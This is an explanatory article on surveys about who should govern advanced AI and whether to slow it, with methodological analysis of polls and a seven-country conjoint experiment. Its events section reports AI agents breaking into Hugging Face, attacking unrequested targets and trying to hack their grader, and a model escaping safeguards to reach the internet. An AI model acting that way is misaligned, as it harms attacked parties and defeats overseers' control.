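# Who should govern advanced AI, and how fast should it develop: what the public and experts prefer

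## What do surveys about governing and slowing AI ask?

Surveys on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) ask who should set the rules for advanced AI and how fast it should be developed. "Advanced AI" loosely means systems much more capable than those in use at the time of the survey, and each pollster defines it differently. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies of AI opinion between 2014 and 2023. They found hardly any surveys that repeated the same questions over many years, and they warn that small changes in terminology can produce very different answers. Surveys can therefore report conflicting results even when their respondents hold similar views.

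### Who could do the governing

Under international governance, several states agree on rules or run the oversight together. The US-China dialogue of September 2026 is a weak example because its terms don't limit what either country may build. The two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Other fields have stronger arrangements. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear sites under binding agreements signed by states.

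National governance means rules or oversight by authorities within one country. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and the state can fine those that don't. The European Union's AI Act also binds companies, but it is harder to classify. The EU's 27 countries share the law, but their national authorities do much of the enforcing, so a German respondent could reasonably call it national or international.

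Under corporate governance, companies govern their own AI through voluntary rules and internal controls. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced one such rule, which it can drop. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on improving later models.

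### Four ways of putting the question

A forced-choice question makes the respondent pick one option from a list. Dreksler and colleagues cite a July 2023 survey in which US voters read arguments for international and for national regulation and then chose between them. This format gives a clear ranking, but it doesn't show how strongly people hold the preference or whether they would be happy with both. An international survey in October 2022 instead let respondents approve of several regulators at once. Between 64% and 70% approved of each of four options: government and existing regulators, a new independent regulator, industry, and a combination of them. If respondents had been forced to pick one, at most one of the four could have passed 50%.

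In a trust rating, respondents say how much confidence they have in one body at a time, so they can distrust all of them. UK adults come close to doing so in the surveys that Dreksler and colleagues review, giving low ratings to both technology companies and government regulators. People may also prefer a body they don't trust. For example, someone who thinks the government is incompetent may still want it, rather than the companies, to write the rules.

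Pollsters also read out a statement and ask whether people agree. Some respondents agree with almost anything, so the results depend partly on which side the statement takes. A July 2023 poll asked US voters whether they agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, and any tendency to agree would have inflated the measured distrust. The October 2022 survey used the statement "AI regulation is not needed", so the same tendency would have lowered measured support for regulation.

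A conjoint experiment is closer to how people weigh an actual proposal. Each respondent sees two policy packages side by side and says which one they prefer. Each package has several features, such as who enforces the rules, how strict they are and what they cost, and a computer sets each feature at random. Packages labeled "international" are therefore, on average, as strict and as expensive as those labeled "national", so if people choose them more often, the reason is either the label or chance.

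Suppose 1,000 people each judge five pairs. They make 5,000 choices among 10,000 proposals, half of them international and half national. They choose an international proposal 2,575 times and a national one 2,425 times. The share of times that people choose a proposal with a given feature, averaged over all the other features, is the feature's marginal mean:

$$\frac{2575}{5000} = 51.5\% \ \text{(international)}, \qquad \frac{2425}{5000} = 48.5\% \ \text{(national)}$$

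The gap is 3 points. With two proposals on the screen, 50% would mean that the feature makes no difference.

The 51.5% is the share of proposals with international governance that people chose, not the share of people who favour international governance. In about half of the pairs, both proposals carry the same governance label, so one wins and one loses regardless of who people think should govern, which pulls the figure towards 50%. In the remaining 2,500 pairs the labels differ, and the international proposal wins 1,325 times, or 53%. That result could come from a public that leans mildly towards international governance or from two committed camps of nearly equal size. It is more useful to compare the effect of changing the governor with the effects of changing other features. If a change in cost moves people's choices by 15 points and a change of governor moves them by 3, then cost matters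 far more to them, at least among the packages on offer.

### How much a percentage can bear

A poll reaches a sample and not the whole population, so its figures would come out slightly different if the pollster ran it again with other people. For a simple random sample of $n$ people in which a share $p$ gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. For a subgroup of 250, such as the young or one party's voters, it is about 6. The margin on one answer's lead over another can be up to twice as wide as the margin on either answer alone, because a respondent who switches sides changes both figures. In the conjoint example, the margin on the 3-point gap is about 2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5 points. The margin is probably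 a little wider in practice, since five answers from the same person tend to be similar.

Samples also contain too many people from some groups and too few from others, and pollsters correct this by weighting. If people under 30 are 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, the pollster counts each of their answers twice and everyone else's as about 0.89 of an answer. This corrects the age balance but reduces precision, so 1,000 responses weighted this way give only about as much precision as 900 unweighted ones. Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster knows about both the respondents and the population. These are typically age, sex, education and past vote. They usually don't include comfort with technology, which is a particular worry for online polls about AI.

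That worry is greatest with opt-in panels, whose members volunteered online. YouGov's are the best known. A probability panel starts from a random draw of the population. Ipsos, for example, recruits its KnowledgePanel by writing to randomly drawn postal addresses. ABC News and The Washington Post used that panel for the AI poll in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The margin-of-error formula assumes a random draw, so a margin published for an opt-in sample also assumes that the volunteers, after weighting, think like everybody else, which is sometimes true. Probability panels have gaps too, because many of the people invited never join.

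### Too fast, carefully, slower, paused, banned

News reports often treat five different questions about the speed of AI as one.

The mildest question is whether AI is moving too fast. Before the 2026 midterm elections, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, offered the answers "too fast", "about right" and "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. People who answer "too fast" aren't endorsing any particular remedy. They might want research to go on as before, but with laws that catch up or help for workers who lose their jobs.

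Asking whether companies should develop AI carefully is even less informative, because almost nobody opposes care. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. In the same speech he said that the country had to be careful with it, as quoted in Ukrainian in Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He and his critics would give the same answer to a question about care, so it cannot measure demand for a slowdown. Importance ratings have a similar weakness. The AP-NORC respondents rated the government's possible priorities separately, so they could call human control of AI, jobs and economic growth all highly important without giving up any of them.

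Slowing means a lower rate of progress, and its advocates often distinguish it from a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slowing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. He wrote that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. CBS News seems to have offered survey respondents a similar distinction in September 2026, since the headline of its *Will AI harm humans?* describes Americans as wanting to slow development but not stop it.

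A pause is a halt, for a fixed period or with no end date. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants one as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He would resume work only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. In everyday use, people also call a delay a pause. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed" the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) posted that passage on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A survey respondent who supports "a pause" may therefore mean a halt or a delay.

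The effect of a ban depends on what it prohibits. A ban on superintelligence, for example, would not apply to today's chatbots. Some proposals would also lift the ban once developers can build superintelligence safely, so it could be shorter than an indefinite pause.

Any of the last three demands can come with conditions. In a coordinated slowdown, the leading countries or companies slow down together. Support is conditional when people want to slow down only if others do, or only if somebody can verify that they have. Amodei and Lifland disagree over how much coordination matters. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as hoping to reduce the risk that far mostly with domestic measures. If a survey question leaves out the conditions, respondents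 have to supply their own, so two people who both say yes may be picturing different policies.

### The events of July to December 2026

Polls from late 2026 were taken during an unusually busy period of AI news. In July, a large number of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats that incident as the most notable in a wave of autonomous security breaches. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, says the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet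 within 6 to 12 months. He adds that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

He wrote the September essay because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Lotz also describes months of calls from researchers and industry leaders for slower development. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

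Governments responded with talks and a voluntary agreement. On 25 and 26 September, Washington and Beijing announced their dialogue and incident channel. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* notes that lawmakers could later turn these measures into law. For now the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Because the companies govern themselves under an agreement the president signed, a survey respondent choosing between "the companies" and "the federal government" could have trouble deciding which answer fits the accord.

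The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Americans who see "superintelligence" in a survey after that date may take it to mean AI in general, including chatbots. The ABC, Post and Ipsos poll followed in October, after AI executives had publicly warned about their own technology and the president had called such warnings a "hoax".

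The US-China talks continued in November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to Chinese state media, Xi urged joint work to keep AI under human control. The leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

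On 30 November Anthropic disclosed its training delay and its 14-day rule, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the accord's signatories met administration officials three days later and accepted some deadlines: an external auditor by 31 December and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. The autumn polls came before the accord's audits, so respondents could judge only its promises.

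## Whom do Americans choose to govern advanced AI?

In October 2023, more than half of a sample of US registered voters wanted treaties, international bodies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to handle most of the risks from advanced AI. In later surveys, Americans put scientific organisations, independent experts or the technology industry first. Some Americans may have changed their minds, but much of the disagreement seems to arise because the pollsters offered different lists of answers.

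### Treaties, international bodies and NGOs as one answer

The 2023 figures come from Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. They asked 396 voters and 118 AI experts who should manage risks from advanced AI, which they defined as next-generation technology "much more capable than current AI technology". Respondents had to pick one of three answers:

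- the companies developing AI technologies
- national governments
- international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs

Each answer ended with the words "should manage the majority of risks", so people could pick one and still want the others to play a smaller part. More than half of the voters and more than half of the experts picked the third answer. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts picked the companies, so fewer than about 24% of voters and 35% of experts could have picked national governments.

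The winning answer combines three very different things. A treaty binds the states that sign it. An intergovernmental organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, answers to its member states. An NGO is a private body that usually has no legal power over anyone, and it doesn't have to be international, so a small American charity that tests chatbots would count. Because this was the only answer for voters who just wanted somebody independent of both Washington and the companies, the result can't show how many voters wanted a treaty.

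The voter figures are also less precise than 396 answers would suggest. The voters were volunteers from an online platform, and the researchers had to weight them heavily by age, race, education, income, religion, region, party and past vote, among other traits. The cost of this weighting was a design effect of 2.8, which means that the weighted answers are only as informative as those of a random sample 2.8 times smaller:

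$$\frac{396}{2.8} \approx 141, \qquad \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{141}} \approx \pm 8 \text{ points}$$

If 51% of the sample chose the third answer, the true figure among voters could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 59%. We can be more confident that this answer came first than that it had a majority, because its 25-point lead over the companies, which 26% chose, is larger than the lead's margin of error of about 14 points.

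The expert sample may have a different problem, self-selection. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had recently published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 1.5% of them completed the survey. The subject line was "Survey on Societal-Scale AI Risks", which gave people with strong feelings about those risks an extra reason to reply. The voters saw only an advertisement for a "Survey About Societal Issues". Weighting can't correct for this, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that especially concerned or unconcerned experts may have been more likely to take part.

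They also found that voters were significantly less willing than experts to leave the risks to national governments, and suggest this is because voters trust governments less. That may be right, but the two groups were probably judging different governments, since the American voters presumably had the US government in mind and the experts came from around the world.

Earlier questions may have affected the answers too. Everyone had already rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms, including a war between the United States and China, a handful of companies gaining extreme influence over the economy, and human extinction. Rating these harms probably made some people view international management more favorably, and the companies less favorably, than they would have without those earlier questions.

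### Who should run the most powerful systems?

In March and April 2025, RAND, an American policy research institute, surveyed 2,000 US adults using a longer list (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). RAND first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, "those that rival or exceed human levels of capability". 48% rated this 10 out of 10, and 78% rated it at least 6. As in the AP-NORC poll, respondents did not have to weigh oversight against anything they might lose by it.

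RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents chose one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above".

Sargent and colleagues treat this as the answer of people who had no opinion or didn't want to give one. The list had no "don't know" option for them to choose. Respondents who cared more about American leadership in AI were also more likely to name an institution, which fits this reading. But some people must have meant that they didn't trust any institution on the list, and RAND's question can't separate them from the undecided. The difference matters because a government could win over undecided people by explaining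 its plans, while people who distrust every institution listed may want a new one.

Among those who chose a form of governance, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. This is weaker evidence for international governance than it might seem, because a public-private partnership could be entirely American, such as a federal laboratory that runs powerful models together with OpenAI. The calculation also leaves out the largest group of respondents, those who chose no form of governance. If 35% had answered "none of the above", for example, half of the rest would be only about a third of the public, split between the two kinds of partnership.

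The words "manage and operate" also make the result hard to compare with the others. The RAND researchers chose them because they thought people would find the question easier than an abstract one about governance, and because some proposals would restrict who may run the most capable models. But operating a technology and regulating it are usually separate jobs, as in aviation, where airlines fly the planes and a government agency sets the safety rules. Someone who wants private firms or a multinational laboratory to operate advanced AI might still want Congress to regulate them strictly.

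Of the same respondents, 72% rated the importance of the United States being the world leader in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). This doesn't necessarily conflict with support for a multinational partnership, since the question didn't rule out one led by the United States.

### Scientists and independent experts

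In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on the most powerful AI, published a poll of 2,000 US adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, describes two kinds of system. "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and pursues complex goals on its own. "Superhuman AI" far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Respondents said who should decide whether and how to develop each one.

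Both times, international scientific organisations came first, national regulatory agencies second, independent scientific organisations third and the technology companies fourth. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the agencies "a very close second" and adds that the two kinds of scientific organisation together had the support of about half of adults.

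This could be described as a narrow win for international governance or a large win for scientists over regulators. The second description seems to me to fit the motives behind the vote better, because independent scientific organisations did well without the word "international". But a scientific organisation differs from a treaty body. It can assess whether a system is safe, but it can't stop a company from building one unless governments give it legal powers.

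The poll also included a quiz on what current AI can do. The middle-scoring group, 61% of the sample, put international scientific organisations first for expert-level AI but national agencies first for superhuman AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people turned to international bodies as the technology became more dangerous, but the top two choices were so close that the switch may be chance. The lowest-scoring 15% put the technology companies first for both. The quiz's content may partly explain this pattern. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who follow warnings about AI would tend to score well and to be wary of the companies.

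*AI Governance*, the third national survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on how to govern AI, also found that Americans trusted independent experts and nonprofits most to ensure guardrails on AI, ahead of technology companies, federal agencies and elected officials. Americans split almost evenly on whether countries should coordinate to manage a slowdown in artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Support fell when Fathom specified that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions.

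In October 2026, a poll offered independent experts and an international organisation as separate answers. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that respondents could pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Entity | Share picking it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
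| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Although respondents could pick three answers, almost four in five did not pick the international organisation. Its support was far below the majority found in 2023. The mention of the United Nations probably put some people off. The question was also about AI in general, so many respondents may have been thinking of chatbots and fake videos, which a domestic regulator could handle. But the most important reason may be that this question listed independent experts as a separate answer. In 2023, people who wanted such experts had to choose the same answer as people who wanted a treaty.

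The term "independent experts" doesn't specify an institution, though, so respondents didn't have to decide who would appoint and pay the experts or whether a company could ignore them. For example, the White House Accord of September 2026 promises outside auditors, but people who want independent experts might not accept auditors working under a voluntary agreement with the companies.

### Congress, the states and the industry

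Fox News has asked registered voters about domestic AI regulators in two ways. In December 2025, it asked them to choose who should oversee AI (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May 2026, it asked how much responsibility each body should have, and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) gives the shares who answered "a great deal". Both polls had about 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points.

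| Body | Should oversee AI (December 2025) | Should have a great deal of responsibility (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | 28% | 54% |
| Federal government | Congress 24%, president 11% | 51% |
| State governments | 26% | 39% |

The industry came first both times, but its lead was too small to be certain, given the margin of error. In December, about one in ten said nobody should regulate AI. The May figures add up to 144%, which means many voters gave a great deal of responsibility to more than one body. At least 5% must have given it to both the industry and the federal government, and the real overlap is probably much larger.

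The industry's lead does not show that voters want AI left alone. In December, women and younger voters leaned towards the industry monitoring its own products, but they were also more likely than men and older voters to want careful development. The word "responsibility" is also ambiguous, since a voter may hold carmakers responsible for building safe cars and still expect the government to test the cars.

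The December answers that Fox reported included no international body. On a separate question in May, voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation or act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently.

### Trust in companies and government since 2018

In an older survey, from 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, asked Americans separately whom they trusted to build AI and whom they trusted to manage it. Their team interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to a sample of 2,000. Half trusted university researchers to build AI and 49% trusted the US military, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). Americans trusted technology companies and NGOs more than the government to manage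 AI, according to the full report from the Center for the Governance of AI (2019).

The gap between the two questions supports the worry about RAND's phrase "manage and operate", which mixes the roles of building AI and managing it. The military is part of the government, yet people who trusted it to build AI didn't necessarily want the government to manage the technology.

The companies' advantage over the government may since have shrunk or disappeared. In 2019, 58% of voters told Fox News that big government was the greater threat to the country's future, and 35% said big technology companies were. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* shows that by 2026, 52% named the companies and 47% the government. The question wasn't about AI, so this is only indirect evidence. Americans are also divided over whether to trust the government with AI. In Pew Research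 Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of adults trusted the United States a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust in it.

People may like the idea of a third party because they are wary of both the companies and the government. NGOs did relatively well in 2018, which suggests that this preference is older than ChatGPT and the recent warnings from AI executives.

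### How the list changes the winner

Splitting or merging the answers in a poll can change which one wins, even if nobody's opinion changes. In Fox's December poll, a combined 61% chose Congress, the president or the states. If Fox had offered "government" as one answer, it would probably have beaten the industry by a wide margin. The sum is only rough, since some people who trust Congress might reject a "government" that includes the president. The Annenberg Public Policy Center offered a narrower choice, asking whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government.

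Splitting the winning answer of 2023 could have had the opposite effect. If 51% of voters chose it and a new list offered treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs separately, an even split would give each 17%, and the companies would win with 26%. To stay ahead of the companies, one of the three would need to keep just over half of the combined support, and nobody knows whether any would.

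Surveys that let people approve of several options at once, like the one in October 2022, may not produce a single favorite. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology competition, found majority support for government regulation, shared rules among companies, independent testing by experts and cooperation between countries. These are compatible, and many Americans apparently want all of them.

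Support also depends on how a poll describes each body. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The report appeared in the same month as the Navigator poll in which only 33% picked a new federal agency. Navigator's respondents could pick only three bodies from a list, and the word "bipartisan" probably made Harris's agency more appealing. "Independent" and "scientific" may raise support for other answers in the same way, though a real institution might not have those qualities.

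Support for the companies varies less when people have to choose. About 26% of voters chose them in 2023, 28% in Fox's December poll and 21% in Navigator's, although Navigator let each respondent pick three options. Support for international governance depends much more on what the question proposes. About half of voters want the United States to coordinate with other countries, but only about a fifth of Americans name an international organisation among the regulators they trust most. Unlike coordination, an international regulator might take the final decision away from the US government.

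## Do people in other countries prefer international rules?

In most of the countries with good evidence, people slightly prefer international rules to national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had people in seven countries choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK chose international rules somewhat more often than national ones. Chinese respondents chose national rules more often, and Americans showed no clear preference. In other surveys, large majorities almost everywhere support international law on AI, but respondents could also support national regulation.

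### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at two Swedish universities, ran their conjoint experiment in December 2025 and published it in July 2026. The 14,239 respondents included at least 2,000 adults from each country. Lundgren and Tallberg cite Ehret's 2022 comparison of public preferences for governing AI across countries as evidence that attitudes to AI regulation depend on the consequences people expect. They argue that earlier studies mostly measured general attitudes in single countries and showed little about which kinds of regulation people would choose.

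Each proposal had three features, and a computer picked one of two versions of each at random:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation in AI
- **Who develops the regulation:** government authorities, or technology firms
- **Level:** national, or international

Respondents compared three pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set, they read a short text on the benefits and risks. The policing text, for example, mentioned efficiency and security as well as bias and privacy violations. For each pair, they chose the proposal they preferred and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

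The survey described AI as technology that lets machines do things that usually need human intelligence, such as understanding language or making decisions. It gave examples such as self-driving cars and medical data analysis, so respondents were judging AI in general rather than advanced AI.

The international option also required fairly little of countries. Respondents read that the rules would be "agreed internationally by many countries", with no mention of the United Nations, inspections or penalties. People who chose these common rules might still reject a body that could enforce them against their own government. The computer set each feature separately, so technology firms would write the rules in half of the international proposals, making those proposals look more like a worldwide industry standard than a treaty.

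### Safety mattered about four times as much as the level of governance

Across the seven countries, respondents chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They chose government regulation 2.9 points more often than regulation by firms, and international rules 2.9 points more often than national ones. The marginal means are therefore about 51.5% for international rules and 48.5% for national ones, the same as in the invented example earlier. The margin of error on that gap is about 0.8 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg registered all three predictions before collecting the data, so the results are less likely to be a lucky find among many comparisons.

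The survey software never showed two identical proposals, so the proposals differed in level in four of every seven pairs. In those pairs, the gap of 2.9 points means that respondents chose the international proposal about 52.6% of the time. When a safety proposal was paired with an innovation proposal, they chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

The order of the proposals on the screen affected respondents' choices more than the level of governance did. Respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%. This doesn't bias the results, because each version appeared about equally often in each position, but it suggests that many people didn't care much about the choice.

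Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated how often people would choose each of the eight possible packages. People would choose international safety rules agreed by governments most often, about 59% of the time, and national innovation rules written by firms least often, about 41% of the time. They would choose national safety rules written by firms 53% of the time, but international innovation rules agreed by governments only 47% of the time. So the average respondent would give up both government control and international scope to get a regulation aimed at safety.

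An international label raised a proposal's rating by only 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. Even the least popular versions scored above the midpoint, so people who preferred international rules weren't generally hostile to national ones.

### Five countries, and the two AI powers

The gaps differ a lot between countries. In this table, a positive number means people chose safety, government or international rules more often, and an asterisk means the margin of error includes zero.

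| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

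Each country has about the same number of respondents, so the pooled figure gives South Africa as much weight as China and isn't an estimate of world opinion. The average gap is almost 5 points among the five countries that prefer international rules, and including China and the United States lowers it to 2.9.

The American result is fairly precise, with a margin of error of 1.3 points, so the true gap is probably between 1 point in favour of national rules and 2 points in favour of international ones. The figures for India, South Africa and the UK are much less precise because their samples contained few people with little education, and the pollster corrected for this by counting some answers 16 or 17 times. The 2,060 weighted Indian responses are therefore about as precise as 300 unweighted ones. When Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the weights, they found preferences in the same direction,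 of similar or slightly larger size.

The British gap is 3 points larger than the American one, but the margin of error on that difference is also about 3 points, so this is not enough to conclude that Britons are more internationalist than Americans. China, however, clearly differs from the other six countries.

Chinese respondents cared much more about who writes the rules than about whether the rules are national or international. They chose government regulation 10.5 percentage points more often than regulation by firms, the largest such gap in the study. The estimates for China imply that people would choose national safety rules written by their government about 58% of the time, and international safety rules written by governments about 54% of the time. So the Chinese preference for national rules seems compatible with accepting an international agreement that governments control.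 Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to choose against their government's position. A conjoint experiment partly hides their reasons, since a choice between two packages doesn't show which feature decided it, but we can't tell how much this reduced any reluctance.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' policies don't match what citizens want. This is convincing for the American government on safety, because it emphasises innovation and American respondents strongly preferred safety. It is less convincing on whether rules should be national or international, because Americans were indifferent between the two and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Both governments do depart from the preferences of people in the other five countries, but those people aren't their citizens.

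### Warfare, policing and the workplace

People preferred international rules most strongly for AI in warfare, choosing them 5 points more often than national ones. The gap was about 2 points each for the workplace and policing. One country can regulate hiring software without much help from others, but a country that limits its own military AI may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Lundgren and Tallberg offer a similar explanation, that AI's effects on other countries are most obvious in warfare.

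Respondents in China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the exceptions. For warfare, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, and Americans again showed no clear preference. An arms agreement would need these two countries more than any others in the study.

The risks of advanced AI may be more like those of weapons than those of office software. If people see them that way, their support for governing advanced AI internationally could be closer to the result for warfare than to the other two. The experiment can't test this, because its questions were about military uses such as attack drones and missile systems, not about an AI that escapes its developers' control.

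Preferences about who writes the rules also depended on the area. People had no clear preference between governments and firms for the workplace, but favoured governments by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. Firms run most workplaces, so people may find it more natural for them to set the rules there. In contrast, the safety preference was about 12 to 14 points in all three areas.

The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger when a topic came last than when it came first, and the preference for government over firms was also stronger later in the survey. Perhaps people formed their opinions as they went along, which would fit a subject few of them had considered before. Each respondent saw the topics in a random order, so order doesn't explain the difference between warfare and the other topics.

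### How careful and how typical were the respondents?

The respondents came from the online panels of Dynata, a survey company. Lundgren and Tallberg set quotas for age, gender and education, but people who opt in to such panels may still differ from the general public. This is a greater concern in India and South Africa, where the samples were especially short of people with little education.

Many respondents also failed an attention check: 39% overall, ranging from 29% in South Africa to 53% in India. The question seemed to ask about their news sources, but the text told them to ignore that and select only radio and TikTok. This was demanding, and someone who missed the instruction might still have read a short table of two proposals. When Lundgren and Tallberg looked only at the 8,631 people who passed, the results hardly changed, and the preferences were if anything slightly stronger.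 Careless answers therefore probably made the gaps look smaller than they are.

The data also come from a single month, before the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the White House accord and the US-China dialogue. Any of these could have changed opinion. The break-in may have made common rules seem more urgent, and the talks may have made them seem more achievable or less necessary.

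### Why Americans can look both indifferent and internationalist

The American result can be reconciled with the October 2023 survey, in which more than half of US voters picked the answer that combined treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs, because the two studies offered different answers. That answer also suited voters who simply distrusted both the companies and their government. The experiment separated the choice between governments and firms from the choice between national and international rules, so distrust of the companies appears as a preference for government, which Americans did show. The choice between national and international rules is closer to the Fox News question on coordinating with other countries, which split voters almost evenly. A split like that would produce a gap near zero.

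The subject also differed, since the 2023 survey was about advanced AI and its risks, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about facial recognition, automated call centres and drones. An American could want a treaty on superintelligence and still want Congress to decide whether the local police may use facial recognition.

Finally, respondents in the experiment had to trade one feature against another, which can hide a preference that most people hold weakly. Suppose a share $p$ of Americans prefer international rules when everything else is equal, but everyone cares more about safety and about who writes the rules. The level then decides the choice only when the two proposals differ in nothing else. Two different proposals can differ in seven ways (in one feature, in two, or in all three), and the computer showed each of the seven about equally often. The gap between international and national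 rules would be

$$\frac{p-(1-p)}{7}=\frac{2p-1}{7}$$

The gap would be 1.4 points if 55% of Americans preferred international rules and 2.9 points if 60% did. Only the smaller gap is within the margin of error of the American result, so trade-offs alone could hide a narrow American majority for international rules but probably not a large one. The hidden majority could be somewhat bigger, because respondents who chose at random would shrink the gap further, and 43% of the Americans failed the attention test.

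Lundgren and Tallberg could check this by counting only the pairs that differ solely in level. The American sample should have about 2,600 of these.

### Approving of every regulator
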